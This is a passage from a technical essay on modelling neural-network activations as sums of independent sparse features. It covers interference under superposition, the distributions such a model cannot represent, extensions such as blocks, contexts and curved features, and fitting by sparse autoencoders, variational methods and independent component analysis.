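The terms from a_2 to a_m are the interference. We can find their variance by starting with one term, a_j (v_1·v_j). Since v_j is a unit vector, the squares of its components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. It is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square is 1/d on average. One of the axes can be v_1, so (v_1·v_j)² is 1/d on average. Since a_j is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average square of the term is p/d.

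The overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, so each term has mean zero, and so does the product of any two different terms. The m − 1 average squares therefore simply add up:

variance of interference = (m − 1)p/d

A small part of this, (m − 1)p²/d, comes from a constant offset that depends on the directions, and the rest comes from variation between inputs. For other strength distributions, the average of a_j² replaces p.

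With d = 768, m = 10,000, p = 0.001 and no noise term, about ten features are active on a typical input. The variance is 9,999 × 0.001/768 = 0.0130, so the standard deviation is about 0.11, compared with a signal of 1.

Suppose we declare a feature present when its read-out exceeds 0.5. For an absent feature, that threshold is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian exceeds it with probability 5.9 × 10^-6, which would give about 0.06 false alarms per input across the 9,990 absent features.

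The true number of false alarms is about seven times higher, because the number of active features varies. With K active features, the variance is K/768. Averaging over the possible values of K gives a probability of 4.3 × 10^-5 per absent feature, or about 0.43 false alarms per input. Half of these false alarms come from the 5% of inputs with 16 or more active features. Missed features are much rarer, at about 0.0004 per input, because each input has only about ten active features to miss.

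The threshold explains about 96% of each strength's variance, so these features are in superposition for any tolerance above 4%. According to a bound from Shi and colleagues, when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear decoder can explain at most d/m of the variance on average, which is 7.7% here.

The formula depends on m and p almost entirely through the expected number of active features, mp. A million features with p = 10^-5 would produce the same standard deviation of 0.11, but with 100 times as many absent features to test, there would be about 43 false alarms per input.

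Arranging the directions carefully would help very little. Shi and colleagues describe another bound, which gives a smallest possible average variance of (m − d)p/d. Reaching it would lower the standard deviation only from 0.114 to 0.110. The forum post *how much superposition is there* also concludes that optimised directions are not much better than random ones in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

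Another post, *some costs of superposition*, uses √(8 ln(m)/d) for the interference from one active feature. That is 0.31 here, much larger than the typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036. The larger value is a worst case, since it comes from a guarantee that m directions exist whose overlaps all stay below it. With ten active features, it would make the interference about as large as the signal.

Real networks show a similar dependence on width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied four families of open language models, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. It found that the models were in strong superposition, meaning they represented all tokens along overlapping directions, and that the squared overlaps shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width.

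But learned directions may be less spread out than random ones. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 directions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The directions became nearly orthogonal only when training explicitly penalised overlap. If the mean squared overlap is μ instead of 1/d, the variance of the interference is (m − 1)pμ.

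### Interference, noise and missing features

Interference is different from the noise term ζ, although researchers often call it "noise" and *SynthSAEBench* uses the phrase "superposition noise". Interference comes from features in the model, and their directions and strengths determine it exactly. It disappears if the directions are at right angles, but not if σ is zero. The noise term is there even if the model has only one feature, and it is independent of the strengths. In the example above, noise with σ = 0.1 would raise the standard deviation of the read-out from 0.11 to 0.15.

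A real layer may also have many weak features that the model leaves out. In a fitted model, ζ has to account for their contribution to the activation vector. Shi and colleagues split a read-out into signal, cross-talk (interference) and a residual that covers both noise and unmodelled structure.

The split of variance between interference and noise therefore depends on the number of features in the model. Suppose the layer has the 10,000 features above but the model includes only 5,000 of them. The interference between the included features has a variance of about 0.0065. The other 0.0065, which comes from the omitted features, is modelled as Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.08.

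This approximation is good when many independent contributions are added and no single one supplies much of the total variance, because their sum is then approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Suppose the model leaves out 100,000 features with random directions, each active with probability 0.001 and with strength 0.1. About 100 are active at a time, and together they add a variance of 100 × 0.01/768 = 0.0013 in every direction, so noise with σ = 0.036 can stand in for them. Their strengths are never negative, so they also add a constant vector, which one constant feature can represent. At 4.4 standard deviations, the Gaussian probability is too low by a factor of about 1.4, compared with seven when ten features were active.

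The approximation works well for one direction at a time but less well for the whole vector. The squared length of the missing part varies about twice as much between inputs as it would under Gaussian noise, because the number of active features changes.

The approximation can also fail if the missing features' directions lie mostly in a small subspace. Their sum may still be Gaussian, but it will have more variance in some directions than in others. Adding a few features with Gaussian strengths can fix this, as it can for noise that a weight matrix has reshaped.

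Dependence between unmodelled and modelled features is harder to fix. Suppose 100 weak, unmodelled features describe details of legal documents and are active only when a modelled feature for legal text is active. Their combined contribution is then large on legal documents and zero elsewhere, but the model's noise has the same variance on every input. Only measurements on real networks can show how common such dependence is.

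The model fails most seriously at estimating rare events when it leaves out features that are strong but very rare. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the model omits a feature that is on for one input in a million, with strength 5. The feature raises the variance along its direction from 0.01 to 0.010025, which would barely affect a fit to typical activations. But the read-out along that direction exceeds 4 on one input in a million, while the probability of this under the Gaussian noise is below 10^-300.

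## Which distributions the model cannot represent

The independent-features model requires features to be independent of one another but allows each feature to have any distribution. It can therefore match almost any distribution along a single direction, but it cannot represent features that exclude one another, imply one another, lie on a curve or grow and shrink together. Some of these failures barely change the KL divergence, even though the model's probability of two features being active at once is badly wrong.

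### What the model can represent

Along any one direction, a single feature with the right strength distribution Q_j can match any shape, apart from the blur added by the noise. For example, a strength that is always −1, 0 or 3 gives three peaks, and a strength that is zero on 99% of inputs and otherwise exponentially distributed gives a skewed shape with a heavy tail.

Features can also be active in any combination, so a few directions can account for very many clusters. The directions can lie at any angle, so the entries of x can be strongly dependent. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, mixed two independent uniform strengths along the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1). The result is uniform over a parallelogram, and the largest value of one entry determines the value of the other. The model also includes every Gaussian distribution, since one Gaussian feature along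 each principal axis reproduces any covariance.

### Uncorrelated and independent

Hyvärinen and Oja also describe a point (y_1, y_2) that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The two entries have zero covariance but are dependent, because exactly one of them is always zero.

The model can still represent these four points exactly. They are the corners of a square, and the directions (½, ½) and (½, −½) produce each corner with probability ¼ if their strengths are independent and each is +1 or −1 with probability ½. Dependence between the entries of x is therefore not evidence against the model, which fails only if no choice of directions gives independent strengths.

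Mutual information measures how far two quantities are from independence. It is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the product of their separate distributions. For the four points, the mutual information between the two coordinates is ln 2 (0.69 nats) along the original axes and zero after a 45° rotation.

A linear map can always remove covariance, but it can't always produce independence. Hyvärinen (2013) explains in *Independent component analysis* that two strengths a_1 and a_2 are independent only if f(a_1) and g(a_2) are uncorrelated for every pair of functions f and g. Zero covariance is this condition for one pair, f(a_1) = a_1 and g(a_2) = a_2. A matrix has finitely many entries to adjust, so it can't satisfy infinitely many conditions for arbitrary data.

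For two on/off features, zero covariance does imply independence, because once their separate probabilities are fixed, only the probability that both are on can vary. Three features can be independent in every pair without being independent overall. Suppose a_1 and a_2 are fair coin flips, and a_3 is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair is independent, but the three features are never all on together, while the model with three independent features gives that outcome a probability of 1/8. The KL divergence is again 0.69 nats.

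### Features that never or always occur together

Suppose two features are each on for 1% of inputs. The table gives the probabilities if the features are independent, if they are always on together, and if they are never on together.

| Features on | Independent | Never together | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| First only | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0 |
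| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |

A model that keeps the two directions and matches each feature's frequency gives the "Independent" column in every case. If the features never occur together, the KL divergence from the truth to the model is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.9801) + 2 × 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0099) ≈ 1.0 × 10^-4 nats

This divergence is tiny, although the model gives a probability of 10^-4 to both features being on, which never happens. The error is also hard to notice in data. In 30,000 random inputs, the model predicts about three with both features on, and there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none even if the model were correct. Ignoring noise, the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the true distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the model allows.

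For exclusive features with a small probability p, the KL divergence is about p² per pair, but it can become large when there are many such features. Suppose every input turns on exactly one of 100 features, each with probability 0.01, as with one feature per word in a 100-word vocabulary. The independent model turns on exactly one feature only 37% of the time, none 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The KL divergence is −99 ln 0.99, or about 1 nat per input.

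Features that always occur together are more expensive, even when there are only two:

0.99 ln(0.99/0.9801) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) ≈ 0.056 nats

This divergence is over 500 times that of the exclusive pair. KL divergence weights each outcome by its true frequency, so it heavily penalises the model for giving probability 0.0001 to something that happens on 1% of inputs. It penalises overestimating a rare outcome only indirectly, through the small amount of probability this takes from other outcomes.

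Replacing the two features with one whose direction is v_1 + v_2 reduces the error to zero. If the second strength is always c times the first, the merged direction is v_1 + cv_2. Merging works only when the strengths stay in proportion. If the two features always switch on together but with independent strengths, the activations fill a region of the plane spanned by v_1 and v_2, and a single direction covers only a line. With two separate features the error is still 0.056 nats, because the features depend on each other only in when they switch on.

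A child feature may be on only when its parent feature is on, while the parent can be on without the child. For example, suppose a dog feature is on for 2% of inputs, and a poodle feature is on for half of those inputs and no others. If a model treats the two features as independent, the dog feature is off in 98% of the samples where the poodle feature is on. The KL divergence KL(true ‖ model) is about 0.042 nats.

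Two different features fit much better. One has the direction v_dog and is on for dogs that aren't poodles. The other has the direction v_dog + v_poodle and is on for poodles. Each is on for 1% of inputs and they never occur together, so the error falls to 1.0 × 10^-4 nats, the same as for the exclusive pair. But no single feature now stands for "dog", so the best-fitting features may differ from the ones people would name.

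### Points on a ring

A network can represent cyclic quantities as points on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that two language models represent days of the week and months of the year this way.

No sum of independent features can produce a full ring. Suppose there is no noise and x always lies on a circle of radius 1. Write x = a_1v_1 + r, where r is the total contribution of the other features, and suppose a_1 can take two different values, s and t. Since r is independent of a_1, any value of r can occur with either one, so r + sv_1 and r + tv_1 must both lie on the circle. This means that r lies on two shifted circles, centred at −sv_1 and −tv_1. Two different circles cross in at most two points, so r has at most two possible values.

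For each value of r, x moves along a straight line as a_1 changes, and a line meets a circle at most twice. So a_1 also has at most two values, and x has at most four. When there are four, they are the corners of a rectangle, as in Hyvärinen and Oja's example. The model could therefore represent four seasons spaced evenly around a circle, but not seven days or twelve months.

Two different distributions stay different when the same Gaussian noise is added to both. A sum of independent features cannot form a ring, so a sum of independent features plus noise cannot match a ring plus the same noise.

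The model's divergence from the true distribution depends on how often the ring is active. Suppose first that every input lies on the ring. A single Gaussian with the ring's mean and covariance then has a divergence of about 1.2 nats if the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and about 3.5 nats if it is 0.01. This Gaussian is also densest at the centre, where the ring has almost no points. Using one on/off feature for each of the seven days gives a divergence of about 0.92 nats.

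Suppose instead that each day appears on one input in 1,000 and the ring is otherwise inactive. Seven separate features then lose only about 2 × 10^-5 nats. This works because the days are separate points. Covering a continuous ring takes many more directions, about 60 if neighbouring points are one noise standard deviation (0.1) apart.

### A scale shared by many features

A hidden quantity can also control the size of many strengths at once. Hyvärinen describes the usual form, in which each strength is a nonnegative scale times an independent number with mean zero, and the scales depend on one another. In the simplest case, all the strengths share one scale. The strengths are then uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated, because the scale is more likely to be large when one strength is far from zero.

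The pattern is common in photographs. *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (Wainwright and Simoncelli, 1999) showed that Gaussian numbers multiplied by a random scale can accurately describe the coefficients of an image's wavelet transform, which splits the image into small patterns at different sizes. This description accounts for both the coefficients' heavy tails and the way their variances rise and fall together.

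For example, suppose each strength is an independent standard normal number times a shared scale, and the scale is 5 on 1% of inputs and 1 on the rest. The strengths have zero correlation, but their squares have a correlation of about 0.28. Each strength exceeds 4 in absolute value on about 0.43% of inputs, mostly when the scale is 5. Two given strengths both do so with probability 1.8 × 10^-3, while independence would give 1.8 × 10^-5. For ten strengths, the two probabilities are 1.9 × 10^-6 and 2.2 × 10^-24.

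With 1,000 such strengths, the average error is also large, at about 27 nats per input for the best model that keeps their directions. Most of this error comes from the 1% of inputs with the large scale. On these inputs all 1,000 strengths are unusually large together, but the model treats each large value as an independent event.

Changing the directions doesn't help. The example's contours of equal density are ellipsoids, and Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) note in *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization* that the Gaussian is the only distribution with ellipsoidal contours that a linear map can turn into independent components. A special case goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, where the only rotationally symmetric distribution with independent entries is a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. *Natural Image Coding in V1* also uses this result.

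Those results concern models with one component per dimension. Adding more features can improve the approximation when there are few dimensions. In a plane, 1,000 features spread evenly over all directions, each on for one input in 100,000, would move about 1% of points far from the centre in nearly random directions, which approximates a round cloud with heavy tails. But the number of directions needed to cover a sphere evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, so this method is impractical when 1,000 strengths share a scale.

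### When a rough model is good enough

When features are sparse and only a few of them are dependent, the model can have a small average error and still get the probability of a joint event completely wrong. Fitting the model by minimising KL divergence makes this likely. If a combination of features has a true probability of 10^-9 and the model gives it 10^-30, the error adds only about 5 × 10^-8 nats to the divergence, so minimising the divergence does almost nothing to correct it. Anyone using the model to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs has to deal with this problem.

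A rough model may be adequate for typical behaviour. In the exclusive pair, the model gets no event's probability wrong by more than 0.0002. For example, the probability that at least one feature is on is 0.02, and the model gives 0.0199. Hyvärinen regards strict independence as "quite idealistic" for real data and suggests asking instead whether assuming it leads to meaningful components. Hyvärinen also reports that independent component analysis tolerates some violations of independence rather well in practice. The Alignment Research Center similarly describes the model as a search for a basis in which independence holds approximately.

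Hyvärinen's point concerns only finding the right directions, and a method can find them correctly while the strengths along them remain strongly dependent. In the shared-scale example, knowing the directions exactly doesn't improve the estimate for ten large strengths. A rough model is safest for questions about one feature, or about sums in which no particular combination matters, and least safe when an outcome requires several features at once.

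Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a much stronger assumption than linear features, and that many distributions are not close to any sum of independent features. They expect this to make their method significantly less reliable until someone finds a richer family that still allows calculation without samples. Richer families are easy to write down, so the important question is how much of the calculation each one still allows.

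### Grouping dependent features into blocks

One extension keeps groups of features independent of each other but allows any dependence within a group. Signal-processing researchers call this independent subspace analysis. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* illustrates it with a party where groups of people discuss different topics, so that voices depend on one another only within a conversation.

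In this version, x = V_1f_1 + V_2f_2 + … + noise, where each block f_k is a short list of strengths and the columns of V_k are their directions. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) describes the model without noise and requires blocks that cannot be split into independent parts, since those parts should be separate blocks. It also assumes that the directions are linearly independent, so there cannot be more features than dimensions.

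Most of the earlier calculations still work. A weight matrix A turns each V_k into AV_k and leaves the strengths unchanged. To find the distribution of a read-out u·x, one lists the joint states of each block, computes how much each state adds to the read-out, and collects the results into a one-dimensional distribution. One then convolves the blocks' distributions, as with single features. Applying a ReLU still produces a distribution outside the family.

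The extra computation depends on the number of joint states. A block of ten on/off features has 1,024, which is manageable, but a block of 30 has about a billion. If a computer stores the strengths on grids, the number of joint states grows as fast as it does for joint read-outs along several directions. Some blocks need much less computation because most combinations never occur. The 100 exclusive features described above have only 100 joint states, and a block that lists those states represents the features exactly.

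Calculating the fit without samples also takes more computation. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the guess at each feature's strength depends on t read-outs of the activation vector, and the running time grows exponentially with t. Guessing the joint state of a block would normally take at least as many read-outs as the block has dimensions, so the calculation soon becomes too slow as blocks grow.

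One also has to decide which features belong together. According to *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, under certain conditions one can run ordinary independent component analysis and then group its components. Engels and colleagues propose two indices for testing a group that is already known. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between two parts of the group over all rotations, so it is 0 for the four corners of a square. The second index measures the largest share of points that lie close to a single line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface). It is at least one half for two equally common exclusive features, because half of the points lie on each feature's own line, but only 2/7 for the seven days of the week evenly spaced on a ring.

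"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. It proposes a version of the superposition hypothesis in which activations are sums of irreducible features, some with more than one dimension, and describes this version as assuming that the features are independent. But the definition separates features that never occur together, such as those for different breeds of dog, and such features are dependent. A probability model that needs independent blocks would have to keep them in one block.

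Blocks become impractical when dependencies form long chains. If feature 1 depends on feature 2, feature 2 on feature 3, and so on, all of them belong in one block. Hyvärinen mentions models that arrange the dependencies in trees instead, which suits features with parents and children. For on/off features in a tree, a read-out takes only a few times more computation than under independence. The computation starts at the tips of the branches and keeps two distributions of the running total for each branch, one for when its parent is on and one for when it is off.

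### Adding a hidden context variable

Another extension adds a hidden variable, such as the type of document, and assumes that the features are independent once its value is known. Each value of the variable has its own feature probabilities and, if necessary, its own directions and noise. This would handle the case of the 100 weak features that are active only in legal documents.

The distribution of a read-out is the average of its distributions in each context, weighted by the contexts' probabilities. The shared-scale example needs only two contexts, one with scale 1 and one with scale 5. In the second context, each strength exceeds 4 with probability 0.42, so all ten do with probability 1.9 × 10^-4. Multiplying by the context's probability of 0.01 gives the correct answer, 1.9 × 10^-6.

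The Alignment Research Center uses the same method in a different problem, estimating how often random true/false values satisfy a long logical formula. Each clause in the formula requires at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold. A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so the simplest estimate is 7/8 raised to the power of the number of clauses. But if most of the conditions require a variable to be true, an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once, and the simple estimate is too low. The improved estimate treats the clauses as independent only for a given number of true variables, then averages over that number. With n variables, this takes n + 1 calculations instead of one.

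The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of context variables, since ten on/off contexts have 1,024 combinations and 30 have about a billion. If each context affects its own set of features, the blocks described above keep the calculations separate and avoid this growth. A layer may also add new contexts to those it inherits, so a layer-by-layer calculation would eventually have to merge some of them, which would introduce error.

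Other models leave out the hidden variable and write the dependence directly into a formula for the density. Hyvärinen describes one in which the density depends on weighted sums of the squared strengths. Its formula contains a normalising constant, which makes the total probability 1 and has no simple expression. Researchers can fit such models to samples without knowing the constant, but the models are a poor choice for estimating tail probabilities by calculation, because those probabilities depend on it.

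### Letting features curve

A third extension replaces a feature's straight line with a curve. For a ring, the feature contributes cos(θ)w_1 + sin(θ)w_2, where w_1 and w_2 are fixed vectors and θ is a random angle. The features remain independent, so the ring is a special kind of two-dimensional block.

A circular feature needs less storage than a general block because one number, the angle, determines the position. Storing 1,000 angles takes 1,000 cells, not the million needed for a two-dimensional grid. One calculates each angle's contribution to the read-out, adds the angle's probability to the corresponding bin, and then performs the convolutions as usual. A weight matrix A replaces w_1 and w_2 with Aw_1 and Aw_2, which may turn the circle into an ellipse. Fitting is the difficult part because one must know or learn the shape of the curve as well as its plane.

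A more radical option is to transform the whole activation space nonlinearly. Lyu and Simoncelli's method first removes the covariances and equalises the variances, then rescales each vector so that the lengths have the same distribution as those of Gaussian vectors. If the original density contours are ellipsoids, the entries of the new vector are independent.

In filtered recordings of natural sounds, linear methods removed only about 20% of the mutual information between the pairs of values closest together in time. The rescaling removed nearly all of it when the gap was under half a millisecond. For pairs more than 2.5 milliseconds apart, which were already almost independent, the rescaling increased the dependence.

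The rescaling also means that the activation vector is no longer a weighted sum of independent terms. Multiplying it by a weight matrix therefore doesn't give a distribution in the same family, and the distribution of a read-out can no longer be calculated by convolution. A context variable for the scale describes the same kind of dependence and keeps both steps exact, but requires one calculation for each value of the scale.

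## Fitting the model to sampled activations

To apply the independent-features model to a real layer, researchers have to find the feature directions, the distribution of each feature's strength and the noise variance. They usually run the network on many inputs, record the activation vector for each, and look for the version of the model that makes those vectors most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy.

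The model's density at x, p(x), is an average over every possible combination of feature strengths, and there are too many to list. Practical methods avoid computing this average. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) estimate the strengths for each input and score that estimate. Independent component analysis (ICA) drops the noise and uses as many features as dimensions, so x determines the strengths exactly.

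### Deriving the SAE loss

Suppose each strength has an exponential distribution, with density μ exp(−μa) for a ≥ 0 and therefore a mean of 1/μ. Suppose also that the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The joint density of an activation vector x and a list of strengths a is the noise density at x − Va times the m exponential densities. Its negative logarithm is

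|x − Va|²/2σ² + μ(a_1 + … + a_m) + a constant

The most probable strengths for a given x are the ones that minimise this expression. Multiplying it by 2σ² and dropping the constant leaves the minimum where it was and gives

|x − Va|² + λ(a_1 + … + a_m), where λ = 2σ²μ

This is the standard SAE loss, a squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty with weight λ. Christiano and colleagues prove the same result as a lemma, with λ = 2μρ. They call ρ the standard deviation of the noise and μ the mean of the prior. But their proof divides the squared error by 2ρ and uses the density μ exp(−μz), so ρ must be the variance σ², and μ must be the rate, which is one divided by the mean. With σ = 0.1, reading ρ as the standard deviation would make λ ten times too large.

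Classical sparse coding solves this minimisation separately for every activation vector. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) does this for several small language models. An SAE instead has an encoder, usually one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, that is trained to output good strengths in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes SAE training as amortised inference because one training run replaces many separate optimisations.

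The title of Mencattini and colleagues' paper refers to a different kind of independence from the one in this model. An SAE for images adds up one penalty per image patch, so it treats the features in neighbouring patches as unrelated. Mencattini and colleagues replace this with a penalty that links neighbours. The independent-features model describes the features within one activation vector and doesn't specify how the vectors of neighbouring patches or words relate.

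Another penalty S(a) corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−S(a)), provided this has a finite integral. The strengths are independent under that prior only if S is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Many recent SAEs instead use a Top-K rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not correspond to an independent prior, because whether a feature can be on depends on how strong the others are.

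### What a single guess leaves out

With only one feature, whose direction v has length 1, the minimisation has an exact solution: a = ReLU(v·x − σ²μ). The SAE subtracts the fixed amount σ²μ from the read-out v·x and sets negative results to zero. The exact distribution of the strength given x is a Gaussian centred on v·x − σ²μ with standard deviation σ, restricted to positive values. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 10, which give λ = 0.2, the SAE's value and the exact distribution compare as follows.

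| Read-out v·x | SAE's guess | Exact average strength | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

The zeros in the SAE's column come from how it guesses the feature values, not from the prior. An exponential distribution gives no probability to zero, so a sample from this model has every feature at least slightly on. The SAE's codes are mostly zeros, so they look quite unlike samples from the prior its loss implies.

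To see what the loss lost, one can compare it with the variational bound. For each x, choose a distribution q(a) over the possible strengths as a guess. Then

−log p(x) ≤ KL(q ‖ prior) + average over q of −log p(x | a)

The two sides differ by the KL divergence from q to the exact distribution of the strengths given x. Averaged over the data, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the cross-entropy, and it stays finite as long as q has some spread. An SAE's estimate of the strengths is a single point, whose KL divergence from a continuous prior is infinite. Christiano and colleagues drop the infinite part, which is the same for every x, so the remaining quantity is no longer an upper bound on the cross-entropy.

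One symptom is that the loss depends on how the strengths are scaled. If all strengths shrink by a factor of 100 and all directions grow by the same factor, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls by 99%. Deng and colleagues therefore fix the length of every direction at 1. The full bound doesn't need this constraint, because rescaling the strengths, their prior and the guess together leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

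A trained SAE also doesn't determine a unique probability model, because its loss depends on σ and μ only through the product σ²μ. For example, λ is 0.1 both when σ = 0.1 and μ = 5 and when σ = 0.05 and μ = 20, so training would produce the same directions and codes. But the probability that a given feature's strength exceeds 1 is 0.0067 in the first model and 2 × 10^-9 in the second. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well without determining how likely they are.

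### Keeping the spread

A variational SAE outputs a distribution over strengths for each input and trains on the variational bound, or something close to it. Two groups tried this in 2025 and reported opposite results.

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), Lu, Zhu and colleagues start from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each feature's strength. They use the variance to decide which features are on for a given input, and report sparser codes than those of SAEs and ordinary variational autoencoders of equal capacity.

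Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found no benefit in a more common design that uses a Gaussian guess and a Gaussian prior for each feature's strength and applies a Top-K rule. They trained it on 512-dimensional activations from a one-layer language model, using 2,048 features with 256 active at a time, and repeated each main configuration with 13 random seeds.

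Public implementations of this design fix the variance of the guess at 1 by default and never sample from it. The KL term is then half the sum of the squared means, so the method is a Top-K SAE with an extra penalty on large strengths. In experiments, Baker and Li could detect no difference between the two once they had matched five implementation details, such as how the initial weights are drawn.

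When the network learned its own variances and sampled from the guess, the Top-K SAE explained only 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the ordinary version. Removing the KL term raised this only to 35%, so sampling caused nearly all of the drop. The noise was changing which features the Top-K rule selected. The strengths just above and just below the cutoff typically differed by about 0.0001, while the smallest noise the design allows has a standard deviation of 0.05. In one trained model, two passes over the same input shared only about 50 of their 256 features, and chance alone would give 32.

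This result, from one small model, is evidence against adding noise before a hard selection rule, but weaker evidence against keeping the spread in general. The prior was Gaussian, which does not favour sparse strengths. Baker and Li suggest randomising whether a feature is on, or using a prior that gives positive probability to a strength of exactly zero.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. In its method, BeFOND, every strength is 0 or 1, and the guess is a probability r_j for each feature. The bound then has an exact formula, so it can be computed without sampling. Compared with an SAE loss, the formula has an extra term proportional to the sum of |v_j|² r_j(1 − r_j), which penalizes uncertainty about the features and is zero when every r_j is 0 or 1.

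BeFOND has no encoder. It refines the probabilities for each input by repeated updates. When the noise has equal variance in every direction, they settle where

log-odds of feature j = prior log-odds + [v_j·(x − expected contribution of the other features) − |v_j|²/2] / σ²

The subtraction inside the bracket makes features compete. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each is on for 10% of inputs, and σ is 0.3. Let x be (0.6, 0.8), the value the second feature alone would produce without noise. The first feature's read-out is 0.6, which would give it a 25% chance of being on if we ignored the second feature. The updates give the second feature a probability of about 0.97. Subtracting its contribution removes nearly all of the first feature's read-out, so the first feature's probability drops to about 0.0005. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder which computes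 one weighted sum of x for each feature cannot give the exact probabilities when directions overlap like this.

BeFOND beat several kinds of SAE on two tests using activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The first checks whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, and the second checks whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged. BeFOND's scores kept improving as the number of features grew from 16,000 to 524,000, while the others levelled off. At the largest size, it matched Google's published SAEs on concept detection after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's SAEs.

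It is unclear how much of BeFOND's advantage comes from keeping the spread. BeFOND also differs from an SAE in its repeated updates and in a learning rule that compensates for how rarely some features are on. One baseline was also an iterative variational method, but with a standard optimiser, so the spread alone probably does not explain the advantage. The tests also measure how useful the features are to people, not whether the fitted probabilities are right.

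Those probabilities can be inaccurate. In the example with two features, the exact probability that the first is on is about 0.012, over 20 times BeFOND's figure. The guess treats the two features as independent once x is known, but they are competing explanations of the same vector and so depend on each other. Christiano and colleagues show that this also affects fitting. If a layer has two on/off features whose directions form a small angle, minimising the variational bound returns a different distribution from the layer's own, even if one knows that distribution exactly and the guess for each feature can have any shape.

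### Independent component analysis

ICA needs no guess. If there are exactly d features, their directions are linearly independent and the noise is zero, then V has an inverse W, the strengths are a = Wx, and the density is

p(x) = |det W| × Q_1(w_1·x) × … × Q_d(w_d·x)

where w_j is the j-th row of W and Q_j is the density of the j-th strength. The usual algorithms find W in three steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean of x.
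2. Whiten it by multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the new vector has variance 1 in every direction and no covariances.
3. Rotate it until the entries are as far from Gaussian as possible.

Whitening helps because it leaves only a rotation to find. If the strengths are scaled to have variance 1, the covariance of the whitened vector is V′V′ᵀ, where V′ is the matrix of whitened feature directions. Whitening makes this covariance the identity, so the columns of V′ are at right angles to each other and have length 1. For d = 768, this reduces the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.

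Higher cumulants can determine the rotation, which the covariance cannot do because it is the same at every angle. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the argument for excess kurtosis, which is the fourth cumulant of a variable after scaling its variance to 1. Along a unit direction with coordinates (c_1, …, c_d) in terms of the true features, the excess kurtosis of the read-out is the sum over j of c_j⁴ times the excess kurtosis of strength j. The squares c_j² add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless one coordinate is ±1. Any direction that mixes features therefore has an excess kurtosis smaller in size than the largest among the features.

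In Hyvärinen and Oja's example, two features with uniformly distributed strengths produce data that fill a parallelogram. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a square, tilted at an unknown angle. The excess kurtosis is −1.2 along the sides and −0.6 along the diagonals, so the sides can be found by looking for the directions where its absolute value is largest. Sparse features stand out much more, because a feature that is on for 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

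A few extreme activations can dominate an average of fourth powers, so the FastICA algorithm usually replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine. It updates all the directions, makes them perpendicular again, and repeats until they stop changing.

FastICA returns directions whether or not independent strengths exist, because neither the whitening nor the rotation tests for independence.

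### Making ICA work on language models

Earlier interpretability work mostly treated ICA as a weak baseline for SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that much of this weakness came from software that often failed to converge on language-model activations. They fitted ICA to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, one layer at a time, using a million activations per layer from random positions in a text collection.

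The first change was to divide each activation vector by its length. Language models produce a few extremely long vectors, which can dominate the covariance matrix used for whitening. On GPT-2 Small, standard FastICA converged on only 2 of 12 layers with raw activations and on 8 after the division.

The usual stopping rule also requires every component to settle, so one oscillating direction out of 768 can make the algorithm reject an entire layer. Liu and Han accept a layer if 95% of the components have settled, and mark the others as unstable. This raised the number of accepted layers to 10, with about a fifth fewer total iterations than the standard method. For layers that still fail, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

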